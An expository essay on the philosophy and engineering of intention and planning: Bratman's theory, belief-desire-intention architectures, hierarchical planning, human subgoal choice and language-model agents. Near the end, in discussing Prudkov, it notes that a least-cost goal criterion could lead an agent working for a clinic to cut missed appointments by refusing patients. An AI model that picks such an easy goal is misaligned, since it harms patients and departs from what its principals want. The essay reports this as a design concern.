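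Sinhababu's account has more trouble with intentions that the agent doubts he will fulfil. Bratman intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows that he tends to go on "automatic pilot" once he is on his bicycle, so he doesn't believe that he will stop. It would still be unreasonable for him to arrange a phone call at home for the time he means to be in the shop. His intention rules out the call even though he lacks the belief that, on this account, is supposed to rule it out. Sinhababu could answer that a fairly high probability of stopping is enough to discourage other plans, but then the intention should rule them out less strongly as the cyclist's memory gets worse, and it isn't obvious that it does.

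Near-ties between desires are also awkward for a reductionist. Sinhababu's example is a woman who changes her mind between vodka and tequila several times on her way to the bar, as small fluctuations change which desire is stronger. This describes ordering a drink well, but a manager who changed schemes whenever his preferences wavered would never get either of them running. A reductionist can say that the manager also wants to finish what he starts, and that this desire favours whichever scheme he has begun. That may well be how people stick to a plan. The dispute is then about what human intentions are made of. Sinhababu limits his claim to human beings and accepts that people could follow Bratman and build artificial intelligences whose intentions are not made of beliefs and desires. A designer can therefore adopt the planning theory's three roles without first settling the dispute about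 people.

### What the video games show about trying

The Simple View, as Bratman calls it, holds that doing something intentionally requires intending to do it. He argues against it with the example of a video game player, which he builds up in stages. With a single game, the player doubts that he will hit the target, but he can still intend to. If he adds a second, unconnected game, he can intend to hit both targets. The two intentions become inconsistent with his beliefs only when he learns that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both. His behaviour, skill and doubts are the same as before, so the link alone causes the problem for the Simple View.

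A defender of the Simple View might say that consistency matters only for intentions about the future. Bratman replies that the player may have planned his games that morning as part of his day, and that his intentions still coordinate his activities once he sits down to play. A defender might also say that the player has good reason to intend to hit both targets, because that is the best way to win the prize. But to win the prize he only has to try for each target, and he can do that without intending to hit both.

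In Bratman's case, the player intentionally hits the first target specifically. He adjusts his aim at it by watching it, and he stops because he sees that he has hit it. If he had instead fired one shot at two targets standing close together, his intentional act would have been hitting one or the other.

Bratman concludes that an agent acting on an intention can do things intentionally without having intended them. He calls everything the agent could do intentionally in acting on an intention the motivational potential of that intention. The player intends to try for the first target, and this intention's motivational potential includes hitting it. We can tell from his other plans whether he also intends to hit it. If he intended to hit the first target, he would have to treat a hit on the second as ruled out, and he doesn't. The distinction between intending something and doing it intentionally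 also helps with effects that an agent foresees but doesn't intend.

Sinhababu's conditions give a different result. He says that a basketball player who shoots from beyond half-court in the last second intends the ball to go in, though she knows it probably won't. By the same standard, the video-game player intends to hit each target, because he wants each hit and believes that aiming makes it more likely. He doesn't believe that he will hit either one, so he has no belief that rules out intending to hit the other. This keeps the Simple View but gives up Bratman's demand for consistency in such cases. Other philosophers, including Richard Holton, suggest that the player has a partial intention to hit each target, much as someone can partly believe that it will rain. Whichever description is right, an agent needs to be able to pursue two incompatible results at once without planning on either,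 and a design that treated every attempt as a settled intention would prevent this.

### Whether deciding creates a reason

Bratman regards it as illegitimate for a decision to make itself right by counting as a new reason to act, which he calls bootstrapping. If intention is a separate state, it may seem to give the agent such a reason. Suppose reminders are slightly better than phone calls, but the manager chooses phone calls because he dislikes the man selling the reminder software. If his decision counted as a further reason for phone calls, it could outweigh the advantage of reminders and make phone calls the right choice, even though he had no good reason to choose them.

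Bratman also thinks that treating the intention as one more reason would make it too weak. If the manager intends to phone patients and knows that this requires another telephone line, the manager must get the line or give up the scheme, rather than treat getting it as one consideration among many. Bratman therefore proposed that intentions set the problems agents reason about and limit the options they consider. He argued that this way of reasoning is justified because it gives agents more of what they want in the long run.

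This justification faces a dilemma that also arises for promises. People may all be better off if they generally keep promises, but that doesn't obviously give someone a reason to keep a particular promise that does no good. If the general benefits of carrying out decisions give someone a reason to carry out each one, the bootstrapping problem returns, because even the manager's spiteful decision gains support. If they don't, the manager has no reason to carry out this decision, even though he has good reason to be the kind of person who carries out his decisions.

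Bratman later adopted the philosopher John Broome's idea that it is irrational to intend an end and believe that some means is necessary while not intending the means. The manager can avoid this combination by getting the telephone line or by dropping the scheme, so the idea doesn't determine which he ought to do. This removes the bootstrapping, but it also leaves him free to drop a good scheme whenever the next step looks tedious. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman therefore argues that consistency, coherence and stability over time are part of how an agent governs its own life, and that this supports a modest bias towards keeping existing plans.

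Another reply is that intentions can provide reasons, but only for actions that would have been rational without them. Both of the manager's schemes were reasonable when he faced a tie, so deciding on reminders could give him a reason to continue with them, but deciding to refuse high-risk patients could not give him a reason to refuse them. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny reject special requirements on intentions and hold that agents have only their ordinary reasons for acting. On this view, switching schemes every week is wrong because it wastes money and confuses the receptionists. That explanation seems sufficient once the manager has signed a contract. The disagreement is about the first morning, when he has decided but nobody has yet done anything. Raz and Kolodny can say that switching then would be harmless, and Bratman can answer that an agent who sees nothing wrong with it has not really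 settled anything.

### The Rubicon model and its experiments

Psychologists have studied whether people think differently after deciding. Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer called their account the Rubicon model, after the river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army in 49 BC, which committed him to civil war. *Action Phases and Mind-Sets* (Gollwitzer, 1990) divides a course of action into distinct phases. Starting from their desires, people choose a goal, plan how to pursue it, act, and evaluate the result. The decision that ends the first phase corresponds to crossing the river.

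The model predicts that each phase brings a mindset suited to its task. In a deliberative mindset, people consider how desirable and feasible a goal is, whereas in an implemental mindset they think about when, where and how to pursue the goal they have chosen. Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) report that several studies found this difference by sampling people's thoughts.

*Deliberative and Implemental Mind-Sets* (Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Steller, 1990) tested whether a mindset would carry over to an unrelated task. Some participants thought carefully about an unresolved personal decision, while others planned in detail a personal project they already intended to pursue. Everyone then continued three unfinished fairy tales, each about a character facing a difficult decision. Those who had deliberated wrote more about characters weighing up what to do, while those who had planned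 wrote more about characters carrying things out.

This first experiment compared deliberating with planning, so the effect might have come from the planning exercise rather than from having made a decision. A second experiment came closer to testing the decision itself. Participants chose between sets of test materials, and either before or after choosing they read other people's thoughts about unrelated matters. They remembered more of the thoughts about whether to do something if they had not yet chosen, and more of the thoughts about how to do it if they had.

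Planning may also make people overestimate their influence. Gollwitzer (2003) describes experiments in which participants tried to make a light come on and then judged how much control they had over it, though they had none. Participants in a deliberative mindset judged this fairly accurately however often the light came on. Those in an implemental mindset were accurate when it came on rarely, but believed they were controlling it when it came on often. Gollwitzer was uneasy about how the experimenters had produced the mindsets, because the implemental group had planned the same trials on which they later judged their control. We therefore can't be sure that a general state of mind caused the illusion.

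Optimism after a decision is sometimes justified. In one study in *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction*, 151 people predicted how long they would take to complete personal goals, and those in an implemental mindset gave shorter times. In a second study, 78 people were asked to return a report. Among those with little motivation to return it, the implemental group predicted they would return it sooner and did, so their predictions were no less accurate. The mindset made no such difference among highly motivated people. This suggests that thinking about how to do something can increase the motivation to do it.

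The Rubicon model describes how people's thinking changes, whereas Bratman's theory also covers how it ought to change. Experiments on the Rubicon model support the claim that settling a question turns people's thoughts towards means. They don't show whether intention is a separate state, because Sinhababu can attribute the same shift to desires directing attention. But they give a manager a practical reason to examine the alternatives before he starts arranging the details, since he may be less able to judge those alternatives fairly afterwards.

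### An architecture that limits deliberation

In 1988, Bratman and two computer scientists, David Israel and Martha Pollack, turned the planning theory into an outline for a program. At the time, most AI planning programs looked for a sequence of actions that would achieve a given goal, while decision theory explained how to choose from a given list of options. An agent has to do both, and the world may change while it is thinking. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* describes a design that uses the agent's existing plans to reduce how much it has to think.

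A means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in the plans the agent already has, and an opportunity analyser proposes new options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. A compatibility filter then checks whether the agent could carry out each option along with its existing plans. Options that pass go to a deliberation process, which weighs them against one another and produces new intentions.

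The filter is useful only if it takes much less work than deliberation. It could, for example, check only whether an option would require the agent to be in two places at once, which a computer can do quickly. Such a simple filter will make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" if it lets through some incompatible options and "clogged" if it blocks some compatible ones. Whether an option passes also depends on how detailed the agent's plans are. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but not with a plan just to buy the book, because the agent could still use a card.

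A filter alone would make the agent stubborn, so the design includes an override, a set of conditions under which the agent will consider an option that conflicts with an existing plan. Bratman and colleagues illustrate it with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to replace the picture tube of a faulty display, but arrives to find that somebody has turned the contrast down. Turning it up would conflict with her plan to replace the tube, but it is so much cheaper that it triggers the override. Rosie deliberates and drops the original plan. In another case, Rosie finds a spare tube of a slightly different type. The difference isn't enough to trigger the override, so she installs the tube she brought.

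Triggering the override doesn't guarantee a change of plan, and it can waste time. If Rosie discovers that she could repair the old tube, she might spend more time comparing repair with replacement than the better choice would save. No designer can set the override's conditions so that the agent deliberates exactly when it is worthwhile, because the agent would have to know the outcome before deliberating. Choosing how sensitive to make the override is part of the larger problem of deciding when an agent should revise an intention.

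### The belief-desire-intention loop

Programmers later built many belief-desire-intention systems around similar components. An early one, the Procedural Reasoning System, was first used to detect faults on the Space Shuttle. These systems typically repeat the following steps.

1. It observes its surroundings and updates its beliefs.
2. It generates options, including ways to carry out its present intentions and new opportunities.
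3. It removes the options that conflict with its present intentions, except for those that trigger an override.
4. It weighs the remaining options and adopts one or more of them as intentions.
5. It works out how to carry out its intentions, often by choosing from a library of stored plans.
6. It performs the next action, drops any intention that it has fulfilled or now believes impossible, and returns to the first step.

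The intentions a program forms in the fourth step affect the second and third steps the next time round. A program without intentions could instead choose whatever action looked best on each pass, with no record of what it had already settled. The two programs might behave identically in a stable situation with one clearly better option. But if two schemes were almost equally good, the program without intentions might work on reminders on Monday and phone calls on Tuesday, and finish neither.

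Likewise, a language-model agent that writes "I will send reminders" in its notes has an intention in Bratman's sense only if its later steps treat the question as settled.

### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

The loop describes what a program does, but it doesn't define commitment. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque offered a definition that uses only beliefs, goals and time. They began with a persistent goal, which an agent *x* has towards a state of affairs *p* when

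PGOAL(*x*, *p*) = GOAL(*x*, later *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, not *p*) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, never *p*), not GOAL(*x*, later *p*)).

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and BEFORE(*q*, *r*) means that *q* must become true before *r* does. In words, the agent has the goal that *p* be true later, believes that *p* isn't true now, and won't give up the goal until it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will. Someone with a persistent goal of sending a letter may be lazy about it, but she can't just lose interest. A second version of the definition also lets the agent give up the goal when its original reason for the goal disappears.

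Cohen and Levesque defined an intention to act as a persistent goal of having done the action, with the condition that the agent believed just beforehand that it was about to act. This condition excludes accidents. If a man intends to phone his sister but reaches her by mistake while trying to call his dentist, he has not carried out his intention.

Creel (2005) explains in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* that this approach keeps the logic simple because it doesn't need a basic operator for intention. It also doesn't imply that agents intend everything they expect to result from their actions. But the computer scientist Munindar Singh showed that the definitions have some strange consequences.

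The most serious objection concerns the link between commitment and action. Cohen and Levesque proved that, under certain conditions, a persistent goal will eventually come true. Singh argued that these conditions are inadequate, because the theorem would imply that the goal comes true even if the agent never tries to achieve it. An agent can refuse to give up a goal without acting on it. For example, a manager could keep "reduce missed appointments" on his list for years, believe throughout that it was still possible, and never contact a supplier.

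Singh also showed that an agent can't intend to repeat an action it has just completed. A persistent goal has to be for something the agent believes isn't yet true, so an agent that believes it has just knocked on a door can't intend to knock again, though people do this all the time. He found another problem with agents that have several intentions at once, as any useful agent will.

Creel tried to repair the theory by revising its assumptions and adding an operator for the fulfilment of expectations, so that intending involves an expectation as well as a commitment. The original theory had already proved useful despite its faults. Nick Jennings used ideas based on it in industrial robotics, and Milind Tambe used them in a system for coordinating teams of agents. A team needs to know that its members won't quietly abandon a shared goal. The persistent goal expresses this commitment well,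 but it is less successful as a full definition of intention because it describes when an agent may stop pursuing a goal without ensuring that the agent ever starts to act on it.

### How deliberation produces an intention

In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff use decision theory to explain how an agent selects the course it will commit to, which neither the loop nor the persistent goal explains. They represent the future as a tree whose branches are the agent's possible choices. Because the agent is uncertain about the world, it has several such trees, each with a probability. The agent turns its beliefs into goals by cutting away the branches it doesn't want to pursue, then forms its intentions by keeping only the best of those that remain.

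In one example, Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives, can defend his seat, run for the Senate or retire. He can also commission an opinion poll before choosing. He believes retirement is possible but doesn't seriously consider it, so it appears in his belief trees but not in his goal trees. He values a Senate seat at 300, his House seat at 200 and a lost Senate race at 100. He is certain to keep his House seat if he defends it.

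If Phil's chance of winning the Senate seat is *q*, standing for it is worth 300*q* + 100(1 − *q*) on average, or 100 + 200*q*. This exceeds the 200 he can get from the House only if *q* is more than a half. He thinks there is a 42 per cent chance that the poll will favour the move. Suppose the poll costs little, and a favourable result would raise *q* above a half while an unfavourable one would leave it below. Then he should intend to commission the poll, stand for the Senate if the result is favourable, and otherwise keep his seat. His intention is a plan with two branches, and he has decided what to do on each before he knows the poll's result.

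Rao and Georgeff also require the trees to match, so that an agent intends only options that are among its goals, and its goals include only options that it believes it has. This prevents Phil from intending to win a seat that he thinks doesn't exist. But choosing the branch with the highest expected value doesn't settle every decision. If *q* were exactly a half, the Senate and the House would have the same expected value, and Phil would still have to pick one. Bratman used this kind of tie in his argument against Davidson, and a program needs another rule to break it, such as taking the first option on the list.

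### The clinic's choice, once through the loop

Suppose a language-model agent is doing the clinic manager's job. It reads the records and updates its beliefs about missed appointments. It then generates four options: refuse high-risk patients, send reminders to everyone, phone high-risk patients in the afternoons, or phone them in the mornings.

Two of these options conflict with plans the clinic already has. The director has decided to keep bookings open to every registered patient, so refusal fails the filter. The receptionists will spend their afternoons moving records to a new computer system, so afternoon calls fail too. The director has told the agent to reopen an existing plan only for an option that would keep at least 100 more appointments a month. Refusal would lose 110 and afternoon calls would gain 60, so neither triggers the override, and the agent doesn't weigh them any further.

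That leaves reminders and morning calls, which would prevent the same number of missed appointments. The agent finds no other reason to prefer either, so it picks the first on its list, reminders. It records this choice as an intention. It must now find out how to send the reminders, how long before each appointment they should arrive, and what to do about patients without mobile phones. Its first action is to ask a supplier for a price.

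The next day a receptionist suggests phoning high-risk patients in the mornings. This option is as good as it was yesterday, but it now conflicts with the agent's intention to arrange reminders and offers no improvement, so the agent keeps to reminders. Suppose the agent then learns that reminders would prevent only 30 missed appointments a month, not 60. Morning calls would now prevent 30 more a month than reminders, but that is still below the threshold of 100. The agent will keep arranging reminders, because the threshold meant to protect the clinic's larger plans also applies to a choice the agent made by list order.

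## Breaking a goal down into subgoals

The clinic's agent intends to send text reminders, but no single action will do that. It must find a supplier, connect the supplier's system to the appointment records and write messages that patients will understand. Suppose the whole job takes twelve steps and the agent could take each step in ten ways. There are 10^12 possible sequences, and a program that checked a million a second would need more than eleven days to check them all. If the job divides into three independent subgoals of four steps each, each subgoal has only 10^4 sequences. The same program could check all 30,000 in 0.03 seconds.

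Subgoals reduce search more on longer tasks. With *b* choices at each of *n* steps, there are *b*^*n* possible sequences, so doubling the number of steps squares the number of sequences. If subgoals divide the task into stretches of *k* steps, the agent needs *n*/*k* searches of *b*^*k* sequences each, so doubling the number of steps only doubles the work. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* gives assumptions under which search shrinks from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

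The independence of the subgoals matters most. If the choice of supplier limits how the agent can connect to the records, it has to plan those two subgoals together. Their eight steps allow 10^8 sequences, which raises the total number to search from 30,000 to just over 100 million. The agent also needs good subgoals, and planning methods differ in how much of the work of finding them a designer does in advance.

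### Stored plans

Anand Rao introduced AgentSpeak in 1996 as a programming language for agents that run the belief-desire-intention loop. The programmer decides nearly all of how goals break down into subgoals by writing a library of plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition under which it applies, and a list of actions and further goals. For example, the goal of reminding a patient might trigger a plan that applies if the patient has a mobile phone. The plan's steps are to look up the number, obtain a message in the patient's language, and send it. The second step is a subgoal, so when the agent reaches it, the agent looks in the library for a plan that achieves it.

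Using a library of prewritten plans requires very little search, and because the agent chooses a plan for each subgoal only when it gets there, it can use its latest beliefs. But it can only use plans that are in the library. If a patient has no phone and the programmer wrote no plan for that case, the goal fails, even if the agent could print a letter and post it.

### Task networks and their limits

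A hierarchical task network also relies on knowledge that people supply, but the planner works out how to combine it. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) describes a traveller who wants to go from Washington to Las Vegas, see a show, get rich and go home. These tasks and the constraints on them, such as getting rich before the show, form a network. A method gives one way to replace a task with smaller ones. The planner might replace the outward journey with renting a car and then driving, and it keeps replacing tasks until the traveller can do each one directly. It then looks for an order that satisfies the constraints.

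Tasks can express things that goals can't. Someone who buys a house achieves the goal of having one but hasn't carried out the task of building one. A round trip to New York is hard to describe as a goal, since it ends where it began. Methods also give the user control over how the planner reaches a goal. In another of Erol and colleagues' examples, a user lets the planner choose driving only if the traveller already has a licence, so the planner can't produce a plan that begins with driving lessons. The clinic's director could likewise rule out plans that refuse a patient by leaving refusal out of the planner's methods.

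But Erol and colleagues proved that, in planning with task networks, no program can determine for every set of tasks and methods whether a plan exists. A program can be guaranteed to find a plan eventually if there is one, but if there isn't, it may search forever. This limit holds even if each method divides a task into at most two others.

The result is surprising because the world in these problems has only finitely many states. A planner that only has to reach a certain state never needs to pass through the same state twice, so it has a finite number of plans to check. A task, however, may require the agent to return to a state many times, and a method can break a task into subtasks that include the task itself, so there is no limit on how long a plan might need to be.

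Erol and colleagues proved the result using a problem already known to be unsolvable in general. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building strings of symbols, and no program can always tell whether two such grammars have a string in common. Methods can imitate a grammar's rules, so two tasks can represent two grammars. Constraints can then force every step of one task to match a step of the other, so that a plan exists only if the grammars share a string.

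Designers can avoid the difficulty by making sure that no task reappears in its own subdivision. Manufacturing often has this structure, since a factory makes the components and then assembles them. Fixing the order of the tasks in every network also works, because the planner can no longer mix the steps of one task with those of another. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* gives another solution, which is to let the planner insert extra tasks without restriction. The user then loses some control, because the planner may insert tasks the user didn't want.

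The proof is about the worst case, and task networks are still useful in practice. Alford (2013) found in *Search Complexities for HTN Planning* that even a small, incomplete set of methods could greatly improve a planner that otherwise worked only from actions and their effects.

### Working back from the goal

An agent without any methods can still find subgoals by working backwards. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built this technique, means-ends analysis, into their General Problem Solver in the late 1950s. The program compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and finds an action that reduces differences of that kind. If it can't perform the action yet, it turns the missing conditions into subgoals and repeats the process. In Newell and Simon's illustration, a father who has to get his son to nursery school needs to cover a distance, which requires a car.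 His car won't start without a new battery, so he needs a repair shop that has one.

The designer supplies only a list of actions, with their conditions and effects, and a way of matching actions to differences between the current state and the goal. The agent can then solve problems that nobody wrote a method for. But it handles differences one at a time, and removing one may bring back another that it had already removed.

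A standard example, usually named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, has three blocks. Block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that starts by getting A onto B will move C to the table and put A on B, but then has to take A off again to put B on C. If it starts by putting B on C, it then has to take the pile apart to reach A at the bottom. The shortest solution moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B, so it starts one subgoal, completes the other, and returns to the first.

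### Options and learned subgoals

A program can also learn its subgoals from experience. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to represent a course of action that takes several steps, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described in 1999 and called an option. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy, which determines how the agent acts while the option is running;
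- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state the agent reaches.

At the clinic, an agent could have an option for filling a cancelled appointment. It can start the option whenever a patient cancels with at least two hours' notice. The option's policy is to phone the people on the waiting list in order. The option ends when somebody accepts or the appointment is less than an hour away. A higher-level policy can treat the whole option as one choice, which shortens the sequence of decisions it has to learn.

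Once someone has decided where an option should end, the agent can use trial and error to learn a policy for getting there. Deciding where options should end is harder. Researchers have often used bottlenecks, such as a doorway that every route between two rooms passes through, but many problems have no obvious bottlenecks. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) note in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* that finding options in their full generality remains a challenge for machine learning. They studied the simpler question of how people choose a single subgoal on the way to a goal.

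### How people choose subgoals

Correa and colleagues propose that people choose subgoals that make planning easier. In their example, someone has to get from work to the post office, a trip she rarely makes. She might first head to a café she often visits because it's easier to plan a route from there, even if that route isn't the quickest.

Their model has three levels. The lowest finds a route to the next subgoal. The middle level chooses a sequence of subgoals that leads to the destination, and scores each stretch by subtracting the length of the route and the time spent searching for it from the score. The top level chooses which places can serve as subgoals by finding the set that gives the best average score over every journey the person might have to make.

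The best subgoals therefore depend on how the person searches. On a simple grid, Correa and colleagues found that a subgoal halfway along the route reduced the work of breadth-first search, which examines every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. It also helped iterative deepening, which follows one route at a time up to a maximum length and then raises the maximum. But it slowed a random walk, because someone wandering at random often reaches the destination without passing through the halfway point.

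To test the model, the researchers had people learn networks of eight places by making journeys through them on a screen. They sampled the 30 networks at random from a much larger set, so they weren't relying on a few with obvious bottlenecks. They arranged the places at random around a circle, so that distance on the screen was unrelated to distance in the network, and during a journey they showed only the links from the current place. Participants then answered questions about ten journeys, such as which place they would set as a subgoal, and chose one place they would like to be able to teleport to. Of the 952 people who finished, 806 had travelled efficiently enough to be included in the analysis.

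Among the theories that derive subgoals from their purpose, the version of the model that used iterative deepening predicted these choices best. It did better than two earlier theories, one that people infer how the environment divides into regions and another that they look for the most compact description of good routes. A simple rule, that people choose places with high betweenness centrality, did better still. A place has high betweenness centrality if many of the shortest routes between other places pass through it. The rule usually picks the same places as the model, so Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use it as a shortcut. It is unclear how, since calculating betweenness exactly requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places. Counting how often they had visited each place would be easier, but this predicted their answers less well.

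Participants who more often named a subgoal had taken shorter routes, although the correlation was modest (−0.29). When a journey had several equally short routes, participants had taken one that included their stated subgoal 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 70.5 per cent expected if they had chosen among those routes at random. The instructions had suggested that subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence of which subgoals people choose than of whether they would use any unprompted. The network also had only eight places, which is few enough to search without subgoals, whereas the savings from subgoals matter most in problems too large to search that way.

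People may not need a special mechanism to develop these preferences. *Learning to Decompose* describes human-like subgoal preferences emerging in neural networks that learned to navigate graphs.

### When nobody can fill in the outline

Planning in outline is risky because the agent may settle on an outline that it can't carry out. Suppose an outline has three parts, and the agent has a 0.8 probability of finding a way to do each one, independent of the others. The probability that it can do all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. With ten parts, the probability falls to about 0.11.

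A hierarchy of planning levels has the downward refinement property if, whenever a problem has a detailed solution, the agent can fill in the details of every outline without changing it. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) gives conditions that guarantee the property and that a computer can check quickly. Many useful hierarchies lack this property. The planning programs Abstrips and AbTweak sometimes ran more slowly with outlines than without them because they had to abandon so many.

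Bacchus and Yang's *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* treats planning as a search through a tree. Each outline of a plan has *B* more detailed versions at the next level down, and each version has probability *p* of being one the agent can develop further. If *p* is 1, the agent never has to go back and try another version. If *p* is less than 1/*B*, most outlines fail, but they fail so soon that the agent wastes little time on them.

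The worst cases lie between these extremes, where an outline that will eventually fail can look promising for several levels. Each further level then multiplies the work of exploring a bad outline by roughly *pB*, on top of the extra work any longer plan would need. If every outline has ten versions and half of them can go further, this factor is five, so four more levels multiply the wasted work by 625. Bacchus and Yang think that very low values of *p* are rare in practice, because outlines usually have many versions, so an unreliable hierarchy will usually fall in this range.

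They also found that a hierarchy usually works better if the probability of success rises towards the lower levels, because the agent is then less likely to fail after doing most of the work. The clinic's agent should therefore check whether any supplier can read the clinic's records before it spends time wording the messages.

The model assumes that the agent can fill in each gap in an outline separately and that each is easier than the original problem. When the gaps interact, as they do with the three blocks, even a sound outline may not reduce the agent's work.

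### Language-model agents that plan first and agents that plan as they go

A language model comes with some of the knowledge that an AgentSpeak programmer has to write down. If someone asks it how to arrange text reminders, it can immediately list plausible subgoals. Designers still have to decide whether an agent should write the whole list before acting or work out each step as it goes.

The best-known method of step-by-step planning is ReAct, short for "reason and act". The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and writes another thought. *ReAcTree* (2025) formally describes a thought as a kind of action that changes nothing outside the agent and produces no new observation. A plan-and-execute agent instead writes a complete list of steps, carries them out, and makes a new plan if something fails. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), ReAct adapts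 easily but can get stuck in loops, while plan-and-execute costs less to run but fails if an early step goes wrong. Many systems combine the two by planning in outline and using ReAct within each step.

Evidence suggests that planning at every step is wasteful. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes a study in which agents used tools to answer questions about data. Agents that wrote a full plan and replanned only when necessary were as accurate as those that reasoned before every action, and used a third to a half as much text. These tasks were well defined, so surprises would rarely have made a plan out of date.

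Constant planning can also make results worse. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often a language model wrote a new plan while it played Crafter, a survival game in which the player collects materials and makes tools, or explored a network it could only partly see. In both settings, the model did better when it planned at intervals than when it planned before every action or never planned. It retraced its steps most often when it planned before every action, which suggests that each new plan tended to undo the last.

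Paglieri and colleagues argue that an agent should write a new plan only if the expected improvement over its current plan outweighs the extra computing, delay and instability. Telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, because it tended to plan either always or never. They therefore trained a smaller model, first on examples that mixed planned and unplanned steps and then by reinforcement learning. It scored slightly higher than a much larger model without this training, with a reward of 0.387 against 0.379, and produced 85 per cent less text. Without the examples, a model trained to plan did worse than one trained only to act. The trained agent could also follow plans written by people, and with these plans it collected diamonds, which it had never done alone.

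An agent may also write a good plan and then not follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked three models to choose a type of plan, write the plan, and carry it out step by step in the style of ReAct. The tasks came from four benchmarks covering household chores in a simulated home, two kinds of work on websites, and repairs to real software. A program then checked whether the agent had completed the steps of its plan in order, allowing for other actions in between.

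On three of the benchmarks, the agents kept to their plans in 12 to 45 per cent of attempts, depending on the model and the task. On the fourth, WebArena, they did so in 42 to 68 per cent. The agents kept to longer plans less often. On one of the website benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73 per cent of its shortest plans but only 6 per cent of those with more than ten steps. An agent that departed from its plan was not necessarily mistaken, since it may have skipped a step that turned out to be unnecessary. But the figures show that a written plan is poor evidence of what an agent will do, and that many of these plans were not intentions in Bratman's sense, because the agents did not treat them as settled.

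Oota and colleagues then built a separate program for each type of plan, which made the agent follow the structure it had chosen. Success rose from 48 to 92 per cent on the household chores and from 36 to 44 per cent on the software repairs. The best type of plan for the chores had the agent try several plans and keep the best result. This helps in a simulation, but a clinic that sends patients three versions of a reminder can't withdraw two of them.

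The agents were also poor at choosing a type of plan. On every combination of model and benchmark, they would have done better using the single best type for every task than choosing one for each task. Enforcing a plan's structure also helped more than relying on the agent to remember it. All three models were fairly small open ones, so the strongest systems may choose better and stray less from their plans.

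### Prudkov's case for building goals and means together

The methods described so far start with a goal and look for a way to reach it. In *On the construction of artificial general intelligence*, Prudkov (2025) argues that a general intelligence must instead construct its goals and means together. He classifies agents by whether their goals and means are fixed in advance or arbitrary, and whether the two arise jointly or separately.

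| | Goals and means arise jointly | Goals and means arise separately |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Animals other than humans; neural networks trained on a set objective | Impossible, because they would not match and the agent could not change them |
| Arbitrary | People, according to Prudkov | Early symbolic programs, such as the General Problem Solver |

Prudkov argues that an agent that forms a goal without regard to the means has to search through all possible means. In a complex world there are too many, and each may lead to further choices. People act efficiently without considering many options, so they can't be working this way. He suggests that an unconscious process builds a goal and a means at the same time and settles on the pair that is easiest to construct. A hungry woman, for example, recalls a few grocery shops with their prices and the routes to them. She can compare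 these shops deliberately, but the cheapest shop in town may not be among them.

One of the two objections Prudkov considers is that people often have goals without any idea of how to achieve them. For instance, he would like to be a winged dragon that roams between the stars, but he has no means of becoming one. He replies that to want this he must already have picked out dragons from everything else in the world, and that such a person has still chosen a means, though an unsuitable one. This reply protects the theory from the objection but seriously weakens it, because if an unsuitable means or the mere selection of a subject counts as a means, no goal could ever be a counterexample.

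The other objection is that people can pursue one goal by different means. Someone who wants to reach the 35th floor of a skyscraper can take the lift, use the stairs or, in an emergency, climb the outside wall. Prudkov answers that each method needs a different mental arrangement with its own lower-level goals, so the goal only seems to stay the same. The subgoals do differ, but a person who finds the lift broken turns to the stairs because she is still trying to reach the 35th floor.

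Prudkov's argument from search rests on too weak a premise, because agents that start with a goal don't have to examine every possible means. They can divide the problem, work back from the goal or reuse a stored plan. These methods sometimes fail, but so does his, since he accepts that the least demanding construction may be wrong. A more modest version of his claim is convincing. Agents often have to change a goal when they learn about the means, as Richardson argued about ends, and a planner that can't fill in an outline has to go back and choose another.

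Prudkov's criterion of least cost is also worrying for an agent that works for somebody else. The clinic manager who lowers the missed rate by refusing patients has found a goal and a means that are easy to construct together, and nothing in the criterion counts against this choice.

### Prudkov's toy model and his claims about language models

To show that his approach can work, Prudkov simulated a simple creature in a field of 200 coloured objects, some of which attracted it and some of which repelled it. Several objects could pull it in different directions at once, so it often became trapped in a small area. He ran four versions 50 times each. One couldn't learn, and two adjusted the connections in a fixed neural network. The fourth could also add new neurons whenever its situation changed sharply, and sometimes grew from 28 goal neurons to about 2,000.

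The growing version touched 61.36 objects on average, compared with 10.44 for the more elaborate of the two fixed networks that learned. The comparison is weak because both of those networks touched fewer objects than the version that couldn't learn, which makes them poor representatives of conventional methods. The growing version also gave some of its new neurons random connections to the neurons that moved the creature, which might have been enough to get it out of a trap. A better test would include a version that added the same number of random connections without following Prudkov's rule for constructing goals.

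It is also unclear whether the creature had goals. Prudkov accepts that wandering through a field without getting stuck isn't clearly goal-directed. His better evidence is that the creature sometimes found its way back after he moved it from a place where it had stayed for a long time. This happened in about a tenth of the longer runs, once the network had grown past 1,500 neurons, and he doesn't know how the creature did it. He reasonably describes the model as purely illustrative.

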